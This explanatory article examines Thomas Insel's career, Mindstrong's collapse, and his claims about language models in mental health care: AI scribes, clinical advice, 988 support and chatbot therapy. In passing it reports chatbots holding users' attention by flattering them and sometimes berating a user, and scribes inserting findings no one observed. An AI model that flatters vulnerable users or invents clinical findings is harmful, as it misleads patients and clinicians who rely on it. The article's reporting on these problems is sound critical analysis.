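# Thomas Insel on generative AI chatbots and access to mental health care

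## Insel's career and his verdict on earlier digital tools

Thomas Insel is an American psychiatrist and neuroscientist who directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the US government's agency for research on mental disorders, from 2002 to 2015. He then joined Google's health science company and later founded start-ups. Since 2023 he has argued in essays and interviews that large language models (LLMs) could ease the shortage of mental health care and improve its quality. LLMs are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to converse, summarise and write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Insel became interested in LLMs after neuroscience research and an earlier generation of digital tools had disappointed him, and he has written openly about both disappointments.

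### From public research to start-ups

According to his own biography, *Meet Dr. Thomas “Tom” Insel*, Insel showed in clinical work in the early 1980s that an antidepressant acting on serotonin could reduce obsessions and compulsions, and he later studied how the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin shape social bonds in rodents. At NIMH he backed neuroscience and genetics. In 2017 he told *Wired* that this had cost about $20 billion and produced good papers, but that he did not think “we moved the needle” on suicide, hospital stays or recovery, a remark reprinted in Mad in America's *Thomas Insel Leaves the Google-Spawned Verily for a Start-Up* (2017). Good Science Project's *Mental Health at NIH* includes a longer version, in which Insel sets the agency's discoveries beside a 33 percent rise in the suicide death rate and a threefold rise in overdose deaths. The behavioural geneticist Eric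 Turkheimer called the late change of mind “profoundly infuriating” and asked how much money NIMH had wasted while it ignored behavioural models.

In 2015 Insel joined the Google company now called Verily to lead its mental health team. He left after less than a year and a half to become president and co-founder of Mindstrong Health. He told BuzzFeed News, in *A Scientist Is Leaving Google For A Mental Health Startup*, that he wanted to build a business from scratch. His later companies include Vanna Health, founded in 2022, which works with community partners to help people with serious mental illness recover, and Benchmark Health, which he co-founded in 2025 and which works on quality standards for digital mental health. In *I Shared 266 Pages of My Life with ChatGPT*, Insel (2025) describes Benchmark as a developer of AI tools for professionals and discloses that he also advises Slingshot,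 the maker of a psychological support chatbot called Ash. He therefore has a stake in the industry he writes about.

### The problem he wants solved

Insel describes three failures in his writing, though he often speaks of one mental health crisis. A tool that helps with one failure may do nothing for the others.

There are too few trained clinicians to meet demand. In their essay *Can Mental Health Care Become More Human by Becoming More Digital?*, Insel and two former Mindstrong colleagues describe this gap as global (Galatzer-Levy, Aranovich and Insel, 2023). They add that telehealth, or care delivered remotely and usually by video, has not closed it. Video lets patients reach distant therapists but does not increase the number of therapists.

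According to the same essay, fewer than half of the people who would benefit from treatment receive it, even in rich countries. Insel (2023), in *Generative AI and mental health*, wrote that most people who have an anxiety, mood or psychotic disorder turn to a professional only once they reach a crisis. Some of them find the system foreign. In *Beyond the Status Quo*, a late-2023 interview with the chatbot company Woebot Health, he estimated that 81 percent of the children in California's Medicaid programme are children of colour, while only about 20 percent of providers are people of colour. However, Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, cites survey data in which the share of US adults in outpatient therapy rose from 9.5 percent to 13.4 percent after the pandemic, to about 36 million people. That percentage is of all adults, including those who need no treatment, so it does not measure how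 much need remains unmet.

People who get treatment often get poor care, and few clinicians measure whether it works. Measurement-based care means scoring a patient's symptoms regularly with a validated scale, such as the nine-item PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression, and using the scores to guide the next step. Chauvin and Insel (2018), in *Building the Thermometer for Mental Health*, reported that only 18 percent of US psychiatrists and 11 percent of psychologists routinely used such scales. The 2023 essay put the share of clinicians at under 20 percent. The first two figures come from studies from 2008 and 2010, and the third from a 2015 report. Insel has remained just as critical. In June 2023 he called mental health care a “data-free zone”, and he told Woebot Health that if start-ups only widen “access to crap, that's not progress”.

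### Mindstrong and the smoke alarm

Mindstrong set out to supply the missing measurements through digital phenotyping, which means inferring mood, thinking and behaviour from data that phones and wearable devices collect. Chauvin and Insel, who both worked at the company, explain that a device first records signals, and machine learning then searches them for patterns that track a person's clinical state. They found movement and voice signals “noisy and nosey”. Mindstrong relied on typing instead. Its app logged the timing of taps, scrolls and keystrokes, such as the pause between the space bar and the first letter of the next word, and ignored the words themselves.

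The app's appeal was that patients had nothing to fill in. In *Mindstrong Health Q&A*, an interview he gave as the company's president, Insel said the app would collect data day and night in a patient's ordinary surroundings and act as a “digital smoke alarm” for relapse, so that a care team could step in before a crisis. He also described a study of 5,000 people admitted to a trauma centre. About a fifth of such patients develop post-traumatic stress disorder within a year, and Mindstrong hoped to identify which ones.

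The evidence for the method was slight. In *Digital biomarkers of cognitive function*, Dagum (2018) reported a pilot by Mindstrong, which he had co-founded. Twenty-seven volunteers aged 18 to 34 took three hours of cognitive tests, and the app then recorded their phone use for a week. Dagum identified 45 recurring patterns of taps and keystrokes and applied 23 mathematical transforms to the timings of each, which gave 1,035 candidate measures. He predicted each volunteer's test scores using a model fitted to the other 26. The correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83.

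Those are high correlations, but with 1,035 candidates and 27 people, some measures will match the scores by chance. Dagum called the results preliminary until someone replicated them in an independent sample. The pilot also covered only memory, language and reasoning. It did not test whether typing could predict a relapse of depression or psychosis, which is what the company was selling. Scientific American's *Can a Mood-Predicting Smartphone App Work?* found that most of the company's key claims had no published, peer-reviewed data to support them.

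Insel knew that a measurement is of little use until someone works out what it means. He and Chauvin compared digital phenotyping with the thermometer, which existed for some 200 years before doctors adopted it. Doctors had no normal range for body temperature until the German physician Carl Wunderlich collated nearly 100,000 observations in the 1860s. Insel and Chauvin also asked how patients would be treated once a phone had detected a problem. At the time, they proposed that a remote clinician treat the patient over the same phone.

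Insel, Isaac Galatzer-Levy and Gabriel Aranovich all left Mindstrong in 2019. In an essay, they explain their doubts through Anna, a history teacher with depression and a heroin addiction, who is a composite of several patients they met there. They worried that they were building “a smoke alarm when Anna needed a fire extinguisher”, and they were unsure that the technology had made any difference to her treatment or anyone else's. Later in the essay, Anna's smartwatch detects that her sleep is getting worse and she contacts her psychiatrist, but she still waits two weeks for an appointment. A composite patient can only illustrate a point, and the three published this account after the company had failed, although the question of how to treat problems once they were detected was already in print in 2018. Their doubts may not fully explain why they left, since Insel also became an adviser to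 California's governor in 2019.

Mindstrong continued without him and raised another $100 million in 2020, for a total of $160 million. Ravindranath (2023), a reporter for the health news outlet STAT, spoke to ten former employees, many of whom had felt intense pressure, including from investors, to sell a product they thought wasn't ready. Dagum told her he had spent far too much time travelling when he should have been in the laboratory. The company gradually became what she calls a run-of-the-mill counselling site. A pilot began in Los Angeles County in 2018, and health workers there soon voiced concern that the predictions did not work, according to STAT's investigation as quoted in UW–Madison School of Education's *UW–Madison’s Goldberg quoted in STAT news report on Mindstrong’s downfall*.

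In January 2023 Mindstrong announced that it would stop treating patients in March, Olsen reports in *Mindstrong sells tech assets to SonderMind, shuts down operations*. It laid off 128 people, sold its technology to SonderMind, a company that matches patients with therapists, and closed. US digital health funding had fallen by around 50 percent in 2022 (MedTech Dive, 2023), so a shortage of money probably contributed to the collapse too. Insel told STAT (2023) that the idea might have been right, “but the execution was not”. This is a generous reading, because the Los Angeles pilot started while he was president and the health workers' complaint was about the prediction itself.

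### Five lessons from the first decade

*Digital mental health care* (Insel, 2023), a commentary assessing the whole industry, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in the same month that Mindstrong announced the end of its services. Investors had put more than $10 billion into the field since 2017, and ten new companies had reached valuations above $1 billion, but researchers were reporting low engagement and little evidence of benefit from randomised trials. The commentary contains no new data. Some of its five lessons rest on published studies and others on what Insel had seen as an insider.

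Insel began by saying that technology was only part of the answer. He said the most successful companies had mostly put existing services online, and AI had not replaced clinicians as its promoters had promised. Diagnosis still needed a human interviewer. Most studies of automated psychotherapy found that it needed a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in or supervises the care, to keep patients engaged. He has research to support this, including a 2022 review of digital programmes for depression. He still expected technology to eventually replace much of what clinicians do.

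Insel's second lesson is about start-up culture. He admires how start-ups pay attention to users and learn from data, but he thinks that rapid growth, quick returns and the motto “move fast and break things” have not helped mental health care. Engineers without clinical knowledge may build a product nobody uses, or solve the wrong problem. He argues that a strong chief medical officer could prevent this, but that companies undervalued the role and very few had a behavioural health expert in charge. He cites no studies for this, and Mindstrong's experience casts some doubt on his remedy, because the company took an unready product to market even though its president had run NIMH.

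Payment was another obstacle. US patients pay for much of their psychiatric care themselves, which seemed to favour selling directly to consumers. But advertising proved expensive, and companies got bad reviews when they refused patients' requests, as addiction treatment sometimes requires. Many companies turned to employers and health plans instead. Some then found that few employees used their apps, and most pilots with insurers never grew. Insurers also tend to pay a fee for each service, and may undervalue care given by video, text or chat. When Insel and his colleagues launched a text-message service, Anna's clinicians pointed out that they could not bill insurers for it.

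The fourth lesson is that the sickest patients were left out. Little venture capital went to companies serving people with psychosis or several disorders at once, although these patients are among the most expensive in the health system. Founders preferred mindfulness apps and online therapy for mild anxiety and depression, which are simpler and appeal to more people. Insel's source for this investment pattern is an earlier article of his own. Mindstrong was an exception because it concentrated on serious mental illness, and Vanna Health is his second attempt to serve those patients.

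Finally, Insel argues that the lack of regulation hurts developers, patients and clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has clear guidelines for testing drugs, but no US agency regulates psychotherapy, whether in person or online. The FDA has tried to review software as a medical device, but programs that change continually fit neither its procedures nor a traditional clinical trial. There is also no system for monitoring harm like the one for medicines. Insel mentions a Justice Department investigation into alleged over-prescribing at one fast-growing company and a Senate inquiry into privacy at three others. Those cases concern the danger to patients, while his claim that developers suffer too is based on experience.

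### Five acts, and the place of language models

Insel saw the effort as a five-act play nearing the end of Act 1, not as a failure, and he expected the acts to overlap considerably. Act 1 expands access by connecting patients with clinicians online. Act 2 improves quality through better training, privacy, links with primary care, contracts that pay for results, and what he calls Telehealth 2.0, remote care that also measures patients' progress. Act 3 is about equity and engagement, and extends care to people whom the system has missed or who distrust it. In Act 4, digital care becomes a normal part of public and private insurance, and a regulator checks its safety and effectiveness. Illness and early death finally decline across the population in Act 5, a result he expected to take at least another decade.

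The order matters because, in Insel's view, access to care alone does not make people better. He noted that more Americans were getting treatment and spending had risen, yet outcomes had worsened over the previous decade. By his figures, deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol rose from 66,392 in 2000 to 244,453 in 2021. These deaths are only a rough gauge of the quality of care, since overdoses also depend on which drugs are in circulation, but the rise is evidence against measuring success by the number of people served.

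Insel had already made one large qualification in the January 2023 article, writing that conversational AI was improving so fast that it might create “a new class of autonomous providers” more engaging than anything before. By June, after trying OpenAI's GPT-4, he was arguing that such models suit psychiatry better than specialties that depend on biopsies and blood tests, because clinicians diagnose mental illness mainly through language and observation and treat much of it by talking. Mindstrong's typing monitor had to infer a state of mind from the rhythm of keystrokes and could only raise an alarm, while an LLM works with what a person says and can reply.

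He also contrasts the older apps, which users tended to abandon, with LLMs, for which hundreds of millions of people are now “voting with their feet”, as he told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). This is a change from the situation he described in 2023, and it removes one of the main reasons for the earlier disappointment. But in the same interview Insel said that good therapists help people change how they think, feel and behave, and “that's just not what chatbots do”. In his February 2026 column he called the evidence on effectiveness “still thin”. A more engaging product also leaves open who will pay for care, who will serve people with psychosis, and who will check for harm.

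Insel's record as a forecaster is also a reason for some caution. He joined Mindstrong hoping to do for mental illness what glucose testing had done for diabetes, and as its president he said that smartphones could solve the problems of access, delay, quality and stigma. In October 2025 he predicted that generative AI would do for psychiatry what DNA did for oncology. Both times he had a position in a company working on the technology. He has been frank about what went wrong at NIMH and at Mindstrong, but he said so publicly only after leaving each one.

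## AI that helps clinicians document, measure, decide and train

In June 2023 Insel described four uses for LLMs in an essay for Microsoft's AI Anthology. Three were tools for people who already provide care: software to record and measure sessions, advice on clinical decisions, and support for workers on the 988 crisis line. The fourth was a psychotherapy chatbot. Insel offered all four as subjects for research and noted that health care requires proof of safety and efficacy. But near the end of the essay he wrote that GPT-4 and its successors could “immediately” help start measuring the results of remote care.

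In late 2023, Insel found tools for clinicians more exciting than a network of robot therapists. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot Health, interviewed him and read out a 1975 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of computer terminals, like telephone booths, offering psychotherapy for a few dollars a session. Insel replied that he would not start there. He was excited that the technology could “improve what humans do”, though he admitted that this was “a little bit prosaic”. When people worried that AI would make mistakes, he asked, “compared to what?” Current care is often poor, so an imperfect tool could still improve it. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires evidence that compares clinicians who use the tools with those who do not.

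### One session through Telehealth 2.0

Insel complained that nobody collects the information video appointments carry about a patient's voice, speech, facial expression and rapport with the clinician. In Telehealth 2.0, a digital scribe would record the session and draft the notes, while other programs would score the patient's behaviour, thinking and mood. In the Woebot interview, he added speech coherence and the therapeutic alliance (the working relationship between patient and clinician) to the list of things to measure. An LLM would then write separate reports for the clinician, the patient and the insurer or public programme paying for the care. The clinician would use the scores to follow progress between sessions and choose diagnostic codes.

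The separate reports would address a problem Insel had just encountered at home. His wife had received an MRI report that she could not understand because it was written for doctors. He thought ChatGPT could rewrite such a report for each reader, in several languages.

An invented example shows how repeated scores could change treatment. Maya starts weekly video therapy for depression with a score of 18 out of 27 on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. She is talkative and likes her therapist, who thinks the sessions are going well, but after six weeks her score has only dropped to 17. The therapist might have carried on for months without seeing that score, but instead asks Maya what isn't helping and considers another method or a referral for medication.

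A paper questionnaire would be enough to help Maya, but the software would produce scores without extra work, which matters because few clinicians do that work now. Darcy told Insel that under 10 percent of clinical psychologists and about 20 percent of psychiatrists practise measurement-based care, and that it can improve outcomes by about 50 percent. She gave no source, though her first two figures are close to older ones Insel has published.

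A scribe converts speech to text, works out who said what and summarises the conversation, and it could make mistakes at any of these steps. In Maya's case, it might mishear her, attribute to her a symptom she had described in her sister, or leave out a passing remark about not wanting to wake up. The mistake would then appear in all three reports. Ekstrom (2026) notes in *Beyond Time Saved* that speech recognition is less accurate for some racial and dialect groups, and that there is very little evidence on sessions held through an interpreter. The patients Insel most hopes to reach include people from these groups and people who need an interpreter.

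Researchers have validated the PHQ-9, so a clinician knows roughly what a fall of five points means. A mood score taken from someone's voice needs the same validation, which Mindstrong never completed for its scores based on typing. Insel called such “vocal biomarkers” “pretty exciting”. He was then an adviser to Ellipsis Health, which analyses voices for signs of depression and anxiety, and to Owl Insights, which sells software for measurement-based care. Both companies appear in his guest biography for Autonomous Health Podcast's *What AI Can Solve in Behavioral Health and What It Can’t*, but neither his essay nor the Woebot interview mentioned either company.

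### Scribes and psychiatric symptoms

Psychiatrists who try an AI scribe tend to like it. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, ran focus groups with eight psychiatrists and four actors in Dubai after mock consultations, some with typed notes and some with a scribe. The psychiatrists said the scribe let them forget the computer and focus on the patient. An actor playing a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder noticed that she had to pick at her dress for longer to draw attention when the psychiatrist was typing. The software also marked topics the psychiatrist had not covered, such as the patient's forensic history.

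The scribe also invented findings. One psychiatrist saw a note that described a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. Another was pleased that a plain question about hearing voices had become "denied auditory hallucinations" in the notes. Bokhari and colleagues were more wary, because such wording can imply an assessment that never took place. Mood and hallucinations are central to a psychiatric diagnosis and are the kind of thing Telehealth 2.0 would score. The study was tiny, none of the psychiatrists had used a scribe before, and no real patients took part.

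A much larger study shows that a fuller record does not guarantee more treatment. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two health systems in Massachusetts. About a quarter came from visits with an AI scribe, and the rest came from visits with a human scribe, visits with no scribe, and visits in the previous year. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, race and past depression, and had GPT-4o rate the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six areas.

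Notes from AI scribes got the highest ratings in all six. The average rating for negative emotion was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 with no scribe in the same period. Yet doctors diagnosed depression, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14 percent of visits with an AI scribe, compared with 17 percent of visits with a human scribe or none. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of doctors taking any of these steps were 17 percent lower with an AI scribe than with no scribe.

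Castro and colleagues suggest that automated notes may make doctors less active, much as autopilot can erode a pilot's skills. But the researchers had no data on the doctors, and those who took up scribes early may have practised differently. Most of the gap was in diagnostic codes, with little difference in prescriptions or referrals. Only 5 percent of the patients had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, so fewer diagnoses need not mean worse care. Still, Insel's plan assumes clinicians will act on better information, and in this study they did not. Mindstrong had the same problem when it built an alarm without a treatment to follow it.

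### Summaries, advice and the lithium example

Summarizing medical records is one of the simpler uses of LLMs, and Insel had seen it at Vanna Health, his company for people with serious mental illness. Its patients may have been ill for many years and have had many hospital stays. He said an LLM could reduce a vast record to 300 or 400 words in seconds, “pretty accurately”, and save hours of reading, but he gave no error rate. A summary that short has to leave out almost everything, possibly including important details such as why a patient stopped a drug ten years ago. Checking it against the record would also take up some of the time saved.

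In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Daniel Barron argues that safety can only be defined for a specific task, since an error in a patient's list of medicines is far more dangerous than one in an appointment. By that standard, Insel's next proposal needs more evidence than the summaries do.

Insel called clinical decision support the most surprisingly useful of the four applications. He had asked GPT-4 about a 27-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who was worried about gaining weight on lithium before her wedding. The response included a summary of the research on lithium and weight, a list of other drugs, and advice to “keep her eyes on the prize”, because marrying a supportive partner might matter more to her than the danger of becoming manic without the drug. Insel admired this as a synthesis that went beyond a summary.

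As Insel reports it, GPT-4's advice is doubtful. Lithium is one of the best-supported long-term treatments for bipolar disorder, and stopping it, especially suddenly, raises the risk of relapse. A manic episode near the wedding could harm the marriage the advice was meant to protect. A careful psychiatrist would ask how severe the patient's past episodes had been and whether she had actually gained weight, and would warn her not to stop the drug on her own. Among the alternatives, olanzapine and quetiapine often cause more weight gain than lithium. Valproate can seriously harm a fetus, so the psychiatrist would also need to ask about plans for pregnancy. GPT-4 may have covered all this, but Insel quotes only six words of its answer and does not give his full question.

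The anecdote shows that a 2023 model could connect medical facts with a patient's life. It doesn't show how often the advice would be right, because Insel chose the case and judged the answer himself. Newer models might answer quite differently. The greater concern is who would rely on the advice. Insel wanted AI to “upskill” emergency nurses, case managers and crisis-line volunteers, but a volunteer may miss a bad suggestion about lithium that a psychiatrist could spot. A fair test would give the same cases to less trained staff with and without the model, and have specialists rate their decisions without knowing who had used it.

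### Training therapists and supporting the 988 line

Insel also expected LLMs to help train therapists. He imagined “very smart avatars”, simulated patients that would give trainees experience of complicated cases, and thought they would be fairly easy to develop. Practice with avatars is safer than live advice because a trainee's mistakes hurt no one, but a trainee could get better at using the software without getting better with people. Insel cited no studies of the method, and a convincing one would observe trainees in later sessions with real patients.

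His ideas for qualified therapists were less definite. He complained that patients usually get what the therapist wants to do, which may not be what they need, and he worried about therapy becoming a “paid friend” and an endless treatment for loneliness. He suggested that a “bot in the loop” might supply some guardrails and standards. Software that reviews recorded sessions could show therapists how closely they follow an evidence-based method. But Insel also said there is good evidence that the therapist matters more than the type of therapy. If so, feedback on method alone would miss much of what helps patients, and the software would also have to assess the relationship, which is harder to score.

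Insel proposed using AI to detect how severe a crisis is and to help the people who answer 988, the US suicide and crisis line, respond in real time. Many of them are volunteers. He proposed this because, he wrote, the country lacked a trained workforce, “so most calls are transferred to 911”, the number for police, fire and ambulance services.

The official figures contradict him. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, analysed reports from crisis centres for the line's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health. Between October 2019 and September 2023, centres in the main sample sent emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0 percent. The national backup centres did so on 1.7 percent of calls. SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line, also states in its *988 Frequently Asked Questions* that a small percentage of callers need 911.

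These data cover only some centres, and most of the calls came before 988 launched in July 2022, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police* pointed out. Centres also differ in how readily they call for help. But in a 2007 sample of four centres that Drapeau cites, the highest rate was 8.5 percent, far short of a majority of calls. If a local centre doesn't answer a call within about two minutes, the network sends it to a national backup centre, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress.

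Insel was right that the 988 line is under strain. Between July 2022 and September 2025, calls rose by about 87 percent and texts by about 260 percent. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, the share of calls answered in the caller's own state in May 2026 ranged from 62 percent in the District of Columbia to 99 percent in Mississippi and Rhode Island, and backup counsellors may know less about local services. Insel wanted AI to help the line respond in more languages, and the need is clear. GAO found that the backup centres work only in English, so people who ask for help in Spanish have no backup and no limit on their wait.

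Judging severity is riskier, because an AI's mistake could send police to someone who did not need them or leave a person without help during a suicide attempt. In Drapeau's main sample, about a quarter of the calls that counsellors classed as an imminent risk led to an emergency dispatch with the caller's agreement, and another quarter led to one without it.

### The warning about electronic health records

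Insel cautioned Darcy that people had been just as hopeful about electronic health records 20 or 30 years earlier. He said the records turned out to be “the worst thing”, “a barrier not a facilitator” that sits literally between clinician and patient. He now hoped that newer technology could fix this problem. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman gives a similar warning in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection. Drawing on the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, he says that electronic records were supposed to improve care but improved only billing.

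Psychiatrists spend an average of 16 hours a week on administration, including records and insurance claims, according to Hong and Emanuel (2025), who also argue for AI help with paperwork. So far, AI scribes have removed only a little of this kind of work, in studies that mostly cover other kinds of doctor. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5 percent with Nabla, relative to the control group, but did not change significantly with Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which would limit any saving, and reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

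Another randomised trial, which introduced an AI scribe to groups of clinicians in stages, found that it saved about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reported a pooled estimate for documentation time that slightly favoured scribes but was too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

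Clinicians nevertheless seem to feel better. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent. The study had no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the fall. Lukac's trial, which had a control group, found smaller improvements in burnout and workload with both scribes, including the one that saved no significant time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. The researchers concluded that the modest time savings could not fully account for changes in burnout. Scribes may help mainly by sparing clinicians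 from having to remember and type while someone is talking.

That would be progress on the barrier Insel described, but researchers have hardly measured it from the patient's side. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of scribes in real clinics and found that none used a validated instrument to assess communication between clinician and patient.

On billing, scribes look more like the records that came before them. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, has published two reports on scribes. Insel sits on its board, according to *Meet Dr. Thomas “Tom” Insel*. When PHTI appointed him to its advisory board, it said members would not choose topics or take part in assessments. The scribe reports came from a task force and a workshop, which are less formal than its assessments. Another advisory board member co-led the task force, whose published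 membership does not include Insel.

PHTI's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), which drew on health systems and companies that sell AI scribes, found emerging evidence of less burnout and mental strain, mixed results on time, and a risk that scribes would lead to higher-paid billing codes. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) estimated the time saved at about two hours per physician per year and concluded that AI was raising billing intensity and medical spending. According to a report promoting the scribe company Suki, one hospital group that adopted a scribe billed 7 percent more visits at the second-highest level of complexity and 5 percent more at the highest, which brought in an extra $1,004 per provider each month. Suki has an interest in showing that its product pays for itself. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios that good data for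 2025 were still missing.

A higher billing code may be accurate, since a scribe may record real problems that a tired doctor would have left out. But insurers and patients then pay more for the same visit, and some insurers have begun to cut payments in response. The effect may be weaker in psychotherapy, where US billing codes depend mainly on the length of the session. Telehealth 2.0 could strengthen it, because Insel wants its scores to inform diagnostic codes and its reports to go to the payer. He would prefer insurers to pay for results, which would remove the reward for recording more illness. Paying for results would also give providers a reason to favour software that reports improvement, so someone independent would have to check the scores.

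## Chatbots as a source of care for people without a therapist

The last of the four uses in Insel's June 2023 essay, a psychotherapy chatbot, could also reach people who have no therapist. The other three, scribes, scores and simulated patients, are only useful to someone who already provides care. Insel has hesitated over chatbots more than the other uses, describing them both as future “autonomous providers” and as a “front door” to human care.

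### How Insel's view has changed

Insel's January 2023 remark about the need for a human in the loop described the apps of the previous decade, while his remark that month about more engaging autonomous providers was a guess about the future, so the two are compatible. That June he asked GPT-4 whether AI could replace human psychotherapists. Its output was that this was unlikely, for reasons such as a lack of emotional connection. Insel was more hopeful and thought later versions could deliver highly structured treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test and change unhelpful thoughts. But he added that patients usually need a human therapist to stay engaged.

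His essay with two former Mindstrong colleagues that autumn was more pessimistic. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote that treatment by a bot “may never be as effective as a person-to-person connection”, however far the technology advances. They argued that the parts of therapy that software copies most easily, such as exercises from a manual, may account for little of patients' improvement. They thought empathy, warmth and accountability matter more and are hard to digitise.

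Insel made no such prediction in his own essays that year, and in January he had expected technology to replace much of what clinicians do, so the "never" may partly reflect his co-authors' views. The prediction is also about effectiveness, while his remark about autonomous providers was about engagement, and a chatbot could be more engaging than a therapist but help less.

In his February 2026 column, Insel called current models the “Model T's” of psychological support, after Ford's early mass-market car, and expected better ones every few months. He also suggested that chatbots might be the place people go first, where software detects distress early and guides them to human care, and that it may be a mistake to see chatbots as a solution in themselves.

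Insel has changed his mind most clearly about engagement. In 2023 he worried that people would abandon digital tools, but by late 2025 he worried that chatbots held people's attention by telling them what they wanted to hear. His idea of chatbots as a front door to care is also new, although he has not given up on them as therapists. In KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, published in April 2026, he predicted a revolution in how people seek support and, in some cases, therapy. His view that therapy should make people face what they have been avoiding has hardly changed.

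### The argument from access

Insel starts from unmet need. He told KFF Health News that most people who need care do not get it, and that of those who do, 40 percent receive "minimally acceptable care". By these figures, fewer than 20 in every 100 people who need care get care that meets even this low standard.

A chatbot is also available at any hour. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues pointed out that a patient sees a therapist at the scheduled time, such as Thursday at 2 p.m., whether or not the patient needs help then. They added that researchers have hardly tested whether fifty minutes once a week works better than ten minutes five times a week. Software can deliver either schedule, or respond to someone who wakes in a panic at 3 a.m.

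Insel also cited data suggesting that people will tell a bot more than they tell a human therapist, because they do not feel judged by it or feel a need to please it. Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, told KFF Health News that he shares more with chatbots because “I don't care about their perception of me”. He also said that the chatbots sometimes berate him or lead him to fight with his ex-wife.

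Insel hopes chatbots could suit people whom the mental health system serves poorly. After trying the Woebot app in 2023, he asked Darcy whether her company could make versions with the language and cultural knowledge of particular groups. She replied that people of colour had formed the strongest bonds with the app in Woebot Health's studies. The company had also asked more than 36,000 users to rate their working relationship with Woebot after three to five days, and their bond scores were in the range for human therapists. However, Darcy was describing her own product, and a strong bond does not show that users recovered. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, also cites evidence of racial and gender bias in LLMs' answers to health questions.

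Insel responds to worries about quality by asking “compared to what?” A chatbot could be a gain for someone on a long waiting list, who may otherwise get no care, but a loss for someone who can pay for weekly sessions and would otherwise see a therapist.

Insel himself raised the main objection to the argument that chatbots expand access to care, saying that access to bad care is not progress. KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026, including one with a $690 annual plan. Many used the word "therapy" in their marketing but stated in small print that they could not diagnose or treat disease. John Torous, a psychiatrist who studies digital tools, warned that people who wrongly believe they have had treatment may delay getting real care. A poor chatbot could therefore be worse than nothing, so the argument from access depends on evidence that chatbots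 work.

### How many people use chatbots for support

In his February 2026 column, Insel guessed that nearly as many people now seek mental health care from chatbots as from human therapists. He took 20 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 160 million people, and assumed that 16 to 18 percent of them were American, which gives 25.6 to 28.8 million. He settled on roughly 28 million, compared with about 36 million adults in outpatient therapy.

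The 20 percent is the weakest part of this estimate. Insel attributes it to “ChatGPT”, which could mean OpenAI or an answer from the chatbot. In his October 2025 essay about his diary, he cited the same source for a figure of 10 percent, which covered personal reflection, journaling and life advice. He later told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had given him a range of 5 to 10 percent for mental health support in autumn 2025. With that range, the estimate falls to 40 to 80 million people worldwide and 6.4 to 14.4 million Americans, well under half the number in therapy.

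OpenAI's published data are mostly counts of messages rather than users, so they don't show whether the 20 percent figure is right. In a study of 1.5 million conversations, summarised in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 11 percent of usage fell into a category called "expressing", which covers play as well as personal reflection. A post on the same data, *chatgpt really does offer mundane*, puts relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9 percent of messages. The share of users seeking support could be much higher, because someone who sends a hundred messages a week might send only two about their divorce. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) does count users, and reports that one in four asks about health care of some kind each week. For 20 percent to be right, psychological support would have to be nearly as common as all health questions together, unless OpenAI classifies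 many emotional conversations as something else.

Surveys are a better guide. A KFF poll cited in Fortune's *chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) found that 16 percent of US adults, and 28 percent of those under 30, had used chatbots for mental health information in the past year. The figure for all adults is already higher than the 13.4 percent in outpatient therapy. By this loose measure Insel's guess was too cautious, though looking up the symptoms of depression is very different from having therapy.

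None of these figures measures how many people have gained access to care. The users counted can include someone who sees a therapist every week and talks to ChatGPT between sessions, someone who had a bad day and would otherwise have phoned a friend, and someone with untreated depression and no insurance. Only the third could gain new access to care, provided the chatbot helps.

All these groups seem to exist. Axios cites a survey in which 49 percent of Americans with ongoing mental health conditions had used LLMs for psychological support in the past year, and Insel accepts that for many people therapy has become "hybrid". In the KFF poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI tools, which fits his argument better. But nearly 60 percent of the adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Although some may not have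 needed to, this counts somewhat against the view that chatbots are a way into professional care.

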